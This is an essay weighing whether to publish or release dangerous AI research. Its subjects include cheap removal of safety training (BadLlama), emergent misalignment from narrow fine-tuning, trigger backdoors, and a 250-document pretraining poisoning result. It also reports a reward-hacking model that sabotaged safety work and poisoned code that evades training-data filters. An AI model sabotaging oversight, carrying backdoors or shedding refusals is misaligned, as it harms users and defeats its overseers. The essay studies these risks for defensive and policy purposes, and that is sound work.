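Researchers were already deciding whether to release harmful fine-tuned models before anyone had described emergent misalignment. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) reported that they had removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, an open model from Meta, for less than $200. Meta had hired more than 350 people for one of the three stages of that training. On a set of 520 harmful instructions, the original model refused 99% and BadLlama refused 2%.

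The team did not publish the weights, the training data or the method. Lermen and colleagues, who did the same to the 70-billion-weight version, explained the reasoning in more detail. They withheld the weights to guard against somebody misusing their model directly, and the dataset and exact method to guard against somebody repeating their work and misusing the result. They also took ordinary security precautions against theft of the model.

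BadLlama did what its user asked, so it was not a model organism of misalignment in the usual sense. The person running a model like BadLlama may be the wrongdoer, while the person running a model that recommends belladonna is more likely to be the victim. Both sets of weights are data hazards, but the case for secrecy was stronger for BadLlama because more of the people who wanted it would have had a bad purpose. Even so, secrecy gave limited protection, because other developers had already posted versions of Llama 2 without safety training, and the leading one refused only 13% of the same instructions.

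GPT-4chan is an example of a model that was restricted only after its release. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned an open model called GPT-J on posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racist and other hateful content. Bots running the model wrote more than 30,000 posts there in a few days. In June 2022 Kilcher published a video about the experiment and put the weights on Hugging Face.

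People then argued publicly about the release on the model's page. In *Decision to Post*, KCramer accepted that there could be reasons to build such a model but asked why Kilcher had let it post unsupervised. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, objected to the open download. She wanted access to follow the rules that medical researchers use for sensitive patient data, which require applicants to describe their project and sign an agreement. At least one such database also requires a course in research ethics. Kilcher asked her to name a concrete harm that was possible with GPT-4chan but not with existing models or "a simple database of swear words".

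Hugging Face changed its position twice. Its chief executive first said in KCramer's thread that the company would keep the model up, since the page carried clear warnings and the company had turned off the tool for trying the model in a browser. He thought researchers could learn from the model. The company then quickly released a feature for restricting downloads and applied it to GPT-4chan, but soon afterwards disabled access altogether. By then, according to The Gradient (2022), people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times. One user had copied the weights to the Internet Archive, and others posted links elsewhere.

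Kilcher was right that a hateful bot was possible without this model, but the release may still have helped someone build one. The Gradient argued that a trained model and the code to run it would make the remaining work much easier for a programmer with no background in AI. It also pointed out that Kilcher was already asking researchers to contact him for the logs of the bots' conversations, and could have done the same with the weights. Nobody in the thread documented a specific injury caused by a downloaded copy, so GPT-4chan is better evidence that withdrawing a model after release fails than that the release did serious damage.

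### Models that stay on a company's servers

Customers could not download the weights of the misaligned GPT-4o versions that Betley and colleagues studied, because OpenAI let them fine-tune and use the model only on its servers. In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI promised continuous automated safety tests of customers' models and monitoring of their use. Betley and colleagues were still able to make and test misaligned versions, but these measures let OpenAI see what people did with such models and turn them off.

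Hosted models can also disappear for commercial reasons. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. It will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January. Unless OpenAI makes an exception, nobody will then be able to rerun the original experiments on those models or train replacements. The shutdown helps safety by removing everyone's access, which is impossible once weights have been released openly. It is also a loss for science, and it will happen whether or not anyone thinks these particular models are dangerous.

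Outside researchers can't examine a hosted model's internal activity, even while the model is available. Hosting alone also doesn't restrict what users do with the model's answers. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an example of subliminal learning in which a GPT-4.1 model trained on the published insecure code passed its misalignment to another model through sequences of numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. A host concerned about this would have to control how the outputs are used as well as who can query the model.

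### Licences, warnings and gates

Most researchers who release a misaligned model rely on a licence, which can forbid particular uses but is a weaker control than hosting the model. Qwen published its 14-billion-parameter model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the model and attach their own terms to the changes. A researcher could therefore forbid people to deploy a misaligned adapter, even though the base model remains free for almost any purpose. To enforce the ban, the researcher would have to find out who had broken it.

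Many releases carry only a warning. The notice in cds-jb warns against deploying the model or acting on its output, and *sdf_can_detangle_em*, another public collection of intentionally misaligned adapters, has a similar notice. A warning won't deter a saboteur, but it helps with what is probably the more likely problem, someone looking for a medical model and choosing one of these by mistake. The warning is easily lost if someone merges the adapter into its base model and uploads the result under another name, because the file may then contain nothing that shows where it came from.

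A login gate like the one Hugging Face offers for datasets can also protect weights, but its effectiveness depends on who reviews the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a gate on a collection of models by default admits anyone who agrees to share contact information, and the owner has to turn on manual review. The default setting therefore doesn't screen recipients, though the owner can use their contact details to warn them about a problem discovered later.

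Palisade Research's *Badllama-3.1-8B* has stricter access rules. The group, where several of the BadLlama researchers worked, later put the weights of this similar model on Hugging Face, but it ignores requests made through the site and asks people to email the authors for research access. This lets some researchers examine a model that the group would once have kept entirely to itself, but the group has to judge each applicant.

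None of these arrangements lets a developer recall a copy. Gated access limits how many people have one, and a licence gives the developer grounds for complaint. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than the developer thought, it can stop further downloads from its own page and ask earlier recipients to delete the file. This favours starting with restricted access, because the developer can loosen it later.

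### When anyone can retrain the model

This distinction arguably matters little for model organisms, since anyone who has the dataset can make the model again. There is good evidence for this from cds-jb, who used the medical dataset to train a newer Qwen model with 14 billion weights but did not redistribute the data, out of respect for its password. The trained model gave misaligned answers to 23.8% of general questions, while the base model gave none.

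Training a model with 14 billion weights on the medical dataset would cost roughly 50 cents for one pass. The dataset has 7,049 examples. If each contains about 200 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), one pass covers about 1.4 million tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the total is about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. A rented processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 20 minutes, and the estimate uses Gade and colleagues' rate of $1.50 an hour.

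The estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten, which would make it $5. It is in line with other reported costs for similar work. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts the cost of removing the safety training from Llama 3 at under $0.50 for the 8-billion-weight version and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-weight version. Even the hosted route was affordable, since the same pass on GPT-4o would have cost about $35 at OpenAI's launch price of $25 per million tokens. Failed attempts and testing would add to these figures, but hardly enough to stop anyone serious.

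Withholding the weights of an organism of this kind while publishing the dataset achieves very little. It might stop people who can download a model but can't train one, though AI coding assistants are making that group smaller. It also denies researchers the exact model that a paper describes. If they train their own and get a different result, they can't be sure whether their method or their copy caused the difference. Lermen and colleagues withheld the dataset and method along with the weights, which made sense for a model whose likely misusers wanted help with wrongdoing. Turner, Soligo and colleagues had less reason to do the same, and once they had published the datasets with a public password, withholding the models would have achieved almost nothing.

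The reply is weaker when training took more than a dataset and a short run. Giving the 70-billion-parameter Llama model its hidden objective took several stages of training. GPT-4chan took about three months to develop, even though its training data were already public. Someone who receives such a model benefits from failed experiments and from choices that no dataset records. The resources needed to repeat the whole project, including the failures, are therefore a better guide to whether access to the weights should be restricted than the resources needed for the final training run.

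## The bare finding as an idea hazard

A team could withhold its weights, datasets and code and still publish the finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task can make it misbehave broadly. A reader with the dataset can retrain the model for a few dollars at most, while a reader who knows only the finding must also write a dataset, choose a model and find out whether the combination works. The hazard of publishing the finding depends on how hard those steps are and what they produce.

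### What a prepared person could work out

Bostrom writes that a general idea "may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires", because such a person can figure out the details. This suggests testing for an idea hazard by asking whether a prepared person could work out the missing details from the general statement alone. If they could, withholding the details protects very little; otherwise, the statement may be safe to publish even when the details are dangerous.

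A statement can show someone with harmful aims that something is possible, or roughly how to do it. A microbiologist who already wanted resistant bacteria would learn how to start from Bostrom's example of growing bacteria across an antibiotic gradient so that they evolve resistance. A successful nuclear test reveals little about how the bomb works, but a rival government learns from it that a bomb can be built, so spending money on its own wouldn't be a waste. Many findings reveal both. A reader of "insecure code makes GPT-4o misaligned" learns that the effect exists and what kind of data to use.

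Whether a bare finding is an idea hazard depends partly on who has the means to fill in the details. For a fission bomb, it was a group of physicists backed by an industrial state. For fine-tuning, it is anyone who can rent a processor for an hour and ask a language model to write some examples. The hazard also depends on how many different sets of details would work. If nearly any set works, nobody needs to learn which one the original team used, but if only one in a thousand does, someone who knows the general finding still has most of the work to do.

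An idea can pass this test and still be only a minor hazard, because Bostrom's definition requires a risk of harm. That risk is very small if nobody wants what the idea would let them make, even if anyone could make it.

### The experiments with insecure code

Betley and colleagues came across emergent misalignment by chance. For an earlier project, they had trained models to write insecure code to see whether the models could describe this habit. According to Jan Betley's account in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the team also asked the models whether they were aligned with human values. The models rated themselves much lower than expected, so the researchers decided to check whether the ratings were accurate.

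The researchers made 6,000 training examples by taking programming requests from an earlier study, removing every mention of security, and pairing the requests with insecure code. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming requests. The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another copy of GPT-4o to score each answer for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. One answer suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory husband. Others praised Nazis or recommended that AIs enslave humans. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, and weaker models such as GPT-3.5 did so much less often.

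The team trained three kinds of comparison model to find out what was responsible:

- *Secure code.* These models trained on the same requests, with sound code in the answers.
- *Requested insecure code.* The answers contained the vulnerabilities, but the user had asked for them.
- *Jailbreak fine-tuning.* These models trained on examples in which the assistant agreed to harmful requests.

None of the three became broadly misaligned in the way the insecure-code models did. The secure-code models show that training on code isn't enough to cause the effect, and the requested-code models show that even vulnerable code isn't enough. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the intent suggested by the training examples, in which the assistant wrongs a user who doesn't know it. The jailbreak comparison shows that the effect is not simply a loss of safety training. The team later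 also found it in a base model, which had never been trained to be a helpful assistant.

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the team picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how often such a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Still, the original model's rate on the eight questions was zero.

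### Whether anyone saw it coming

Publishing a result reveals very little if everyone in the field already expects it. Before releasing their results, Betley and colleagues gave other researchers a long list that mixed the real results with plausible invented ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, reported that these researchers found the real ones highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that experts failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey.

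The design guards against hindsight bias, which was common after the paper came out. Mowshowitz collected reactions from people who called the result obvious, and thought most of them were misremembering what they had believed. One commentator who admitted being surprised would have expected the model to get worse at everything and start volunteering to hack things. Another was surprised despite having predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb its other preferences.

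The survey is still weaker evidence than it sounds. Evans himself later called it "a little survey". Respondents were also reacting to specific results, and the most surprising part was the content of the model's answers. Some might have found it quite believable that training a model to do one bad thing makes it somewhat worse elsewhere, without imagining the dinner party with leading Nazis. An idea hazard depends on the general claim, which was probably less surprising than the examples.

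Even so, nobody seems to have been looking for this effect in early 2025, so the announcement revealed that something unexpected was possible. Surprise shows how much readers learned, not how dangerous the finding is, since they could have learned something of no use to a wrongdoer.

### Other teams fill in the details

The paper first appeared in February 2025, and by June other teams had produced the effect with their own data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues used bad advice on medicine, finance and sport. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including law, mathematics and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers misaligned it whatever the subject, and more strongly than insecure code did, while fine-tuning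 it on the correct answers had no such effect.

Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives only a score for each. When they rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers, it became misaligned in many of the subjects they tried, although nobody had written bad answers for it to copy. They took this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it.

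Both teams could read the full paper and download its data, so their results don't isolate what the bare sentence conveys. But the effect still appeared when they replaced the dataset, the subject matter and, in one case, the training method, which is good evidence that the original details were not essential. OpenAI's researchers are about as well prepared as anyone could be, but they used most of that expertise to explain the effect, and generating wrong answers about car maintenance takes no special skill.

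There is also evidence that the result depends on details such as the choice of model and training data. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned both times, and these were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers written by people, rather than by a language model, caused broad misalignment only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. When they had a model cheat on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

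The failures on smaller models are hard to reconcile with Turner, Soligo and colleagues' success with models of a billion parameters or fewer. The most likely explanation is the difference in training data. In a 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans suggested that a weak model may not understand why it is nasty to give a beginner code with an undisclosed vulnerability. Bad advice about swallowing bleach is easier to recognise as bad. Evans added that some of the variation between models remains unexplained.

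A person who knows only that "narrow fine-tuning yields broad misalignment" might choose the wrong data or model and fail to reproduce the result. Trying again would take an afternoon and a few dollars. The missing details don't stop the finding from being an idea hazard, because a prepared person can supply them, though not always on the first attempt.

### What a wrongdoer would gain

The case is much weaker on harm. The insecure-code models still refuse most harmful requests, so they are little help with a crime. In his April 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans stressed that they do not behave like jailbroken models, and other researchers have since seen much the same. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with risky financial advice but found no strong sign of misalignment on a standard test of harmful requests. They concluded that the training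 mainly changes how a model answers innocent questions.

Anyone who wanted a compliant model already had a better method. Gade, Lermen and colleagues showed in 2023 that $200 was enough to remove the refusals from Llama 2-Chat. In Betley and colleagues' comparison, the jailbreak-tuned models complied with harmful requests without developing the broader misbehaviour, which would only be a nuisance to a criminal.

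Someone who instead wants a model that harms its users can train directly for the harm they have in mind. To get a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, they would fine-tune it on dangerous medical advice, and they gain nothing if it also has opinions about world domination. The broad effect is also unreliable and hard to steer. Even GPT-4.1 answered normally about half the time, and Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuned models with the same score on the eight original questions differ in the kinds of misbehaviour they show.

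The people who most want a broadly and unpredictably misaligned model are the researchers who study it.

### Planting bad examples in someone else's data

Sabotage needs separate treatment because a saboteur doesn't need the model to obey. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on data from an outside supplier, and someone at the supplier wants the model to misbehave. Before 2025 this person could have expected bad programming examples to produce bad programs. The finding suggests that the same examples could also corrupt the model's behaviour in areas the company wouldn't connect with programming. Betley and colleagues list data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, among the risks. They add that screening fine-tuning data may be harder than reviewers thought, since the data need not contain the harmful behaviour that results.

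The amount of bad data required makes such sabotage difficult. Betley and colleagues, citing the work at OpenAI, put the threshold for insecure code at 75% or more of the training examples. A saboteur who could only add to a file of 6,000 sound examples would have to add at least 18,000 bad ones, and the company would probably notice that its dataset had quadrupled. The threshold may be lower for other kinds of data, and a saboteur inside the supplier could replace examples instead of adding them.

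Betley and colleagues also trained models that became misaligned only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message. Evans noted in the April 2025 talk that this version of the attack may be harder to detect, and that much of the dataset can consist of good examples. Hidden triggers were already well known in 2025, however, and the insecure-code finding only added to the kinds of misbehaviour a trigger could set off.

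A saboteur also probably wouldn't want the broad effect. Whoever controls most of a company's programming data can already make its model write exploitable code, which is worth money. A model that also recommends hitmen is likely to alert the first person who tests it. The finding gives a saboteur a new option, but for most purposes it is worse than exploitable code. For this kind of attack, the data in a collection like that of Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues is more worrying than the bare finding, because it contains thousands of tested datasets that look harmless.

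### Deciding before publication

The usual advice on dangerous ideas is to decide whether to share them before publishing anything, because an idea, unlike a dataset on a website, can't be taken back once people have read it. A less strict practice is to announce the result but withhold the method.

Nuclear physicists tried both secrecy and publication in 1939. The discovery of fission became public that January, and any competent physicist could then ask whether a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, who feared a German bomb, asked colleagues in America and France to keep their measurements private. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, in March and April. Within days of the April paper, German scientists wrote to their government about the possible uses of uranium.

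Secrecy worked better in 1940, when it had a narrower target. Szilard and others persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbed very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. A German measurement then made graphite look unsuitable, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference the secrecy made. In Bostrom's terms, the physicists failed to contain an idea but had more success with a piece of data. In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred from the disappearance of fission papers from Western journals that the Americans were working on a bomb.

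In a joint statement on cryptography on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had first informed the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries. A timeline might help a rival laboratory guess how hard the search was. By contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had publicly described two attacks in July, when neither affected any system in use.

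Because of the December announcement, every well-equipped laboratory now knows that there is a flaw to find. The companies accepted this because owners of vulnerable systems need time to change them. The compromise is workable because the owners can act without knowing what the flaw is. They only have to move to newer standards that rest on different mathematics.

With emergent misalignment, the finding is harder to separate from the method. The finding is that a certain kind of training has a certain effect, so stating it gives away most of the method. Betley and colleagues could have announced that some narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment without mentioning insecure code. That would have hindered an imitator very little, since training on wrong answers about health or car repair works at least as well. It would have hindered developers more, because a company that fine-tunes models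 can't stop doing so and needs to know which data to avoid and what makes similar data safe. The paper's controls are its most useful part for this purpose. The team published everything, including the datasets, the training code for open models and instructions for repeating the work on OpenAI's models.

The team still had to make the decision first, and its survey suggests an easy way to inform it. A list that mixes real results with invented ones reveals little to readers, because they can't tell which are real. Their answers show how much the bare statement would add to what the field already believes. Secrecy is pointless if experts find the statement obvious, but if they are astonished, the team has reason to stop and ask what somebody could do with it. For emergent misalignment, the answer would have been reassuring.

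### The same sentence as a warning

The best argument for publishing is that developers can cause the effect by accident, without having read the paper. Betley and colleagues made a model that admired Nazis without trying to. Fine-tuning is routine in industry, so somebody else would probably have stumbled on the same effect, perhaps in a product. Withholding the finding would have delayed the few people who might misuse it, but left everyone else exposed to the effect.

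This argument depends on accidents being realistic, and the original experiment was artificial, since few companies would train a model on 6,000 examples of sabotaged code. Anthropic's work on reward hacking is more persuasive because the training was close to the company's normal procedure for teaching models to program. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the cheating model tried to sabotage the work when Anthropic ran it on a real codebase for safety research.

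Evans also said that some of Anthropic's "helpful-only" models had turned out to have malicious tendencies of their own, which the company had neither intended nor noticed. AI companies keep such models, which answer every request, to measure what their systems could do without safeguards. The case is slightly at odds with the jailbreak comparison of 2025, in which training a model to comply did not make it broadly misaligned. Evans thinks that training a model to help with all kinds of wrongdoing probably gives it a somewhat bad disposition in general.

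A warning is more useful when its recipients can act on it. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. They also found a pattern of internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona", that sometimes revealed the problem before their ordinary tests did, and they propose using such patterns as an early warning. But the repair may be less thorough than it looks. Rao and colleagues at first saw a misaligned model recover after only 40 good examples and stay well behaved when they tried to misalign it again. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time.

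Researchers disagree about whether developers can avoid misalignment by stopping training earlier. Betley and colleagues thought not, because skill at the task and misalignment were too closely connected in the 32-billion-parameter model they examined. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and came to the opposite view. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping before it appeared kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, it kept 75% and 87%. With GPT-4o, where they could not inspect intermediate copies, training in much smaller steps removed about three quarters of the misalignment with almost no loss of task performance.

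Schreiber and Goldstein tested more models, and their result is more useful if it holds. But the last safe point ranged from step 8 to step 36 of a 40-step run. A developer can find it only by testing a programming model several times during training on questions unrelated to programming. Developers had no obvious reason to do that before February 2025.

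## Repetition and emphasis as attention hazards

By the summer of 2025, anyone who followed AI research could have known about emergent misalignment, and much of the later writing about it repeated published information. Bostrom calls the risk of drawing attention to known ideas an attention hazard. He reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary "faces a vast search task" in finding the best one, and pointing to a few potent ways makes the search easier. Emphasizing an old idea can therefore make an adversary more likely to choose it, even if it reveals nothing new.

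### What a pointer saves

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose an adversary has a list of N options that look equally plausible, and exactly one of them works. The adversary tests them one at a time, and each test costs c and gives a clear answer. The working option is equally likely to be anywhere in the order, so the search takes (N + 1)/2 tests on average and costs c(N + 1)/2. With 100 options and $1,000 a test, the average cost is $50,500.

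Now a respected laboratory singles out one option as especially dangerous, and the laboratory is right with probability q. The adversary tests that option first, at a cost of c. If it fails, which has probability 1 − q, the other N − 1 options take another N/2 tests on average. The expected cost is therefore c + (1 − q)cN/2. For the same 100 options:

| Chance that the pointer is right | Expected tests | Expected cost |
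|---|---|---|
| 1% (no better than a guess) | 50.5 | $50,500 |
| 10% | 46 | $46,000 |
| 50% | 26 | $26,000 |
| 90% | 6 | $6,000 |
| 100% | 1 | $1,000 |

The pointer matters most to people with little money. An adversary who can afford only five tests has a 5% chance of success without a pointer and a 52% chance with one that is right half the time. The pointer can also affect whether anyone tries at all. Someone who values success at $10,000 wouldn't begin a search that costs $50,500, but would pay $1,000 for an even chance of success.

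In this model, an idea hazard instead adds the working option to the adversary's list. If that option is missing, the adversary spends $100,000 testing the other hundred and finds nothing. Adding it, even unmarked, lets the adversary succeed at an average cost of $51,000. In practice, a newly published idea also tends to be singled out, since people talk about what is new.

In the model, repeated coverage and replication also have different effects. A second article with the same content matters only if it reaches someone new, because it doesn't change q for an adversary who read the first. A replication can raise q from, say, 50% to 90% even for an adversary who has followed the subject closely.

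These assumptions make a pointer look more valuable than it usually is. In practice, some options are more plausible than others, and an adversary with some experience already favours certain ones. Several options often work, and if nine of the hundred did, the unaided search would take about ten tests instead of fifty. The saving is also proportional to c, so a pointer saves very little when an option costs $5 to test.

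### The al-Qaeda memo

People who write about attention hazards often cite a memo about biological and chemical weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, sent to its military chief, Muhammad Atef, on 15 April 1999. Zawahiri wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", referring to frequent public warnings about how simple such weapons were to make.

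The quotation can be traced to Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who paid $1,100 for two used computers after his laptop was smashed while he was covering the war in Afghanistan, as ArtsJournal (2004) recounts from his article in *The Atlantic*. Thieves had taken them from an al-Qaeda office in Kabul the night before the city fell in November 2001. The *Journal* reported on the files that December, and a US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used one of the machines, according to the Taipei Times (2002). Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, an early summary of the *Journal* story, described the memo as "apparently written by" Zawahiri. The memo is probably genuine, but its familiar English wording comes from reporting by Cullison and the *Journal*.

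It is less certain that Zawahiri was right about his own group's motives. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, which quotes the memo at length, dates al-Qaeda's committee on weapons of mass destruction to the early 1990s, so its leaders can't have been wholly unaware of such weapons until Americans worried aloud about them. George Tenet, a former CIA director, thought the spur was the Aum Shinrikyo cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It may instead have been a television appearance in November 1997, in which the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington, though that link is conjecture. Still, the memo is direct evidence that one adversary noticed which dangers his enemies kept mentioning and drew a conclusion from it.

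The programme that followed had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 and achieved very little. The microbiologist Zawahiri recruited could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A second man took over the work in a laboratory in Kandahar, which al-Qaeda abandoned after the American-led invasion. In terms of the model, al-Qaeda learned from American alarm which option to test first, but the alarm did not make the test any easier, and the group could not manage it.

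*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes an older case of the same kind. According to the paper, when states publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, they signaled to Japan that Western powers thought the weapons useful. Japan then developed and used them. Nobody could have kept the treaty secret, and few people would argue that the states should not have signed it.

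### The 250-document study

When Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest study yet of poisoned pre-training data in October 2025, they considered whether publicity would encourage attacks. They were concerned about backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, so larger models, which train on more data, would take more material to poison.

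Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were meant to teach a deliberately trivial behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. They varied the number of poisoned documents and, for the two smaller sizes, the amount of clean data, and ran each combination three times. A hundred poisoned documents were too few to work reliably, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

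The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. A common figure in earlier work was 0.1%, which for those models would have been 260 million tokens, about 620 times as many.

The researchers also used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Insecure code, by contrast, seems to cause emergent misalignment only when it makes up most of the training examples. A narrow response to a trigger is apparently easier to plant than a broad change in behavior.

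The study is mainly an attention hazard. Souly and colleagues point out that the attack was already in the literature, as was the argument that tampering with public training data is practical. They released no code or data. But they gave readers a reason to take the attack seriously, since someone who had dismissed it as needing hundreds of millions of tokens would now reconsider. The figure of 250 poisoned documents is also new information, so the study is partly an idea hazard too.

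### Three reasons for publishing

Anthropic conceded in its announcement that the result might encourage people to try such attacks, and gave its reasons for publishing anyway. These reasons need separate assessment because later evidence affects each one differently.

Anthropic expected defenders to gain more than attackers. An attacker has to plant documents before the developer trains on them, so the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model for the attack. This advantage extends to anything planted before the study came out, but it depends on inspection finding the poison. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found, in experiments on small models, that some poisoned data did little by itself and created a backdoor only when combined with clean data, so a developer who tested each batch separately could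 miss it.

Ordinary filters may not help much either. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to the programs that gather training data. Two thirds of the code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public set of code filters, close to the 95.0% for real code, because the filters check a document's form, not its correctness. Faulty code is easier to make than a working backdoor, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, but it suggests that developers still have to build the defender's advantage.

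Anthropic also thought that the number of documents had never held attackers back, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make it longer. It argued that their main difficulty was getting material into a training set at all. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that getting pages into Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many training sets are drawn, is not very hard. They found 564 documents there from three anti-AI web addresses. Getting through a dataset builder's selection looks harder, since they found only one such page in FineWeb, a finished dataset built from that archive. So access does limit attackers, though less than Anthropic implied.

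An attacker's backdoor must also survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues had not tested this, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since reported that some backdoors survive it in small models. That result came from poisoning 0.1% of the data rather than a small, fixed number of documents.

Anthropic's strongest reason for publishing is that defenders suffer most from attacks they believe are impossible. A developer who trusted the old percentages would have looked for hundreds of millions of suspicious tokens and ignored a few hundred thousand. The mistake was in the published literature, so it misled everyone who relied on it, including small teams and the volunteers who assemble public datasets. A private warning to the leading laboratories would have missed most of them. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*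 says the UK AI Security Institute likewise published to raise awareness and prompt developers to protect their models. This reason seems enough to justify publication even without the other two.

### What followed

Poison Fountain appeared in December 2025, two months after the study. The timing is suggestive, but Zhang and colleagues do not connect the two, and activists were interested in poisoning well before. Nightshade, a tool for artists that alters images to corrupt the models trained on them, had 250,000 downloads in the five days after its release in January 2024. There is little sign in Zhang and colleagues' data that the study set off a rush. They searched 25 Reddit communities for discussion of practical measures against AI, from tools that disguise artwork to boycotts, and found 3,312 instances. Only 151 of these (4.6%) involved data poisoning, though their definition excludes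 most posts about Nightshade. The count would also miss saboteurs who don't discuss their plans on Reddit.

The measurements may have helped the activists more than the original study did. In 11 Reddit threads, people asserted that the tools' output would get past the filters on training data, and in 16 they expected the filters to catch it. Zhang and colleagues have now answered the question in the activists' favour for one service's code. They also report a minor formatting change that would get much more of another tool's output through. They did this so that developers would improve the filters, which is a good reason, but in the search model, publishing these results clearly raises q for an option that was already public.

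The press mostly widened the audience. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reveals that as few as 250 malicious documents are all it takes to poison an LLM's training data* brought the result to people who play video games, few of whom were likely to attack or defend a language model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, presented poisoning as both a security problem and a form of protest, a framing that might appeal to some readers. The number was still in circulation fourteen months after the study, when Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, introduced the subject to business readers with the claim that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model.

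Coverage can also introduce new ideas for misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted a man who worried that saboteurs might make a model slightly less helpful to people of a particular culture or language, which would be harder to notice than gibberish. This use is more disturbing than anything in the experiments, and readers could have first learned of it from the business magazine.

### Emergent misalignment as a repeated story

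Betley and colleagues' result has been repeated at least as often. Other teams soon followed it up, and *Nature* published it in 2026. Publication there gave the finding more credibility and brought it to readers well beyond machine learning, though anyone who had read the original paper already knew the general finding.

This repetition has probably done little harm, because criminals and saboteurs have better options than a broadly misaligned model. A pointer to an option that doesn't work wastes only one test, and tests are cheap. At $5 each, an unaided search through 100 options would cost about $250 on average, and a pointer that was right half the time would save about half of that. Emphasis on poisoning somebody else's pre-training data matters more, because testing it takes far more money or time. The attacker must train a model from scratch or wait for the target to finish training.

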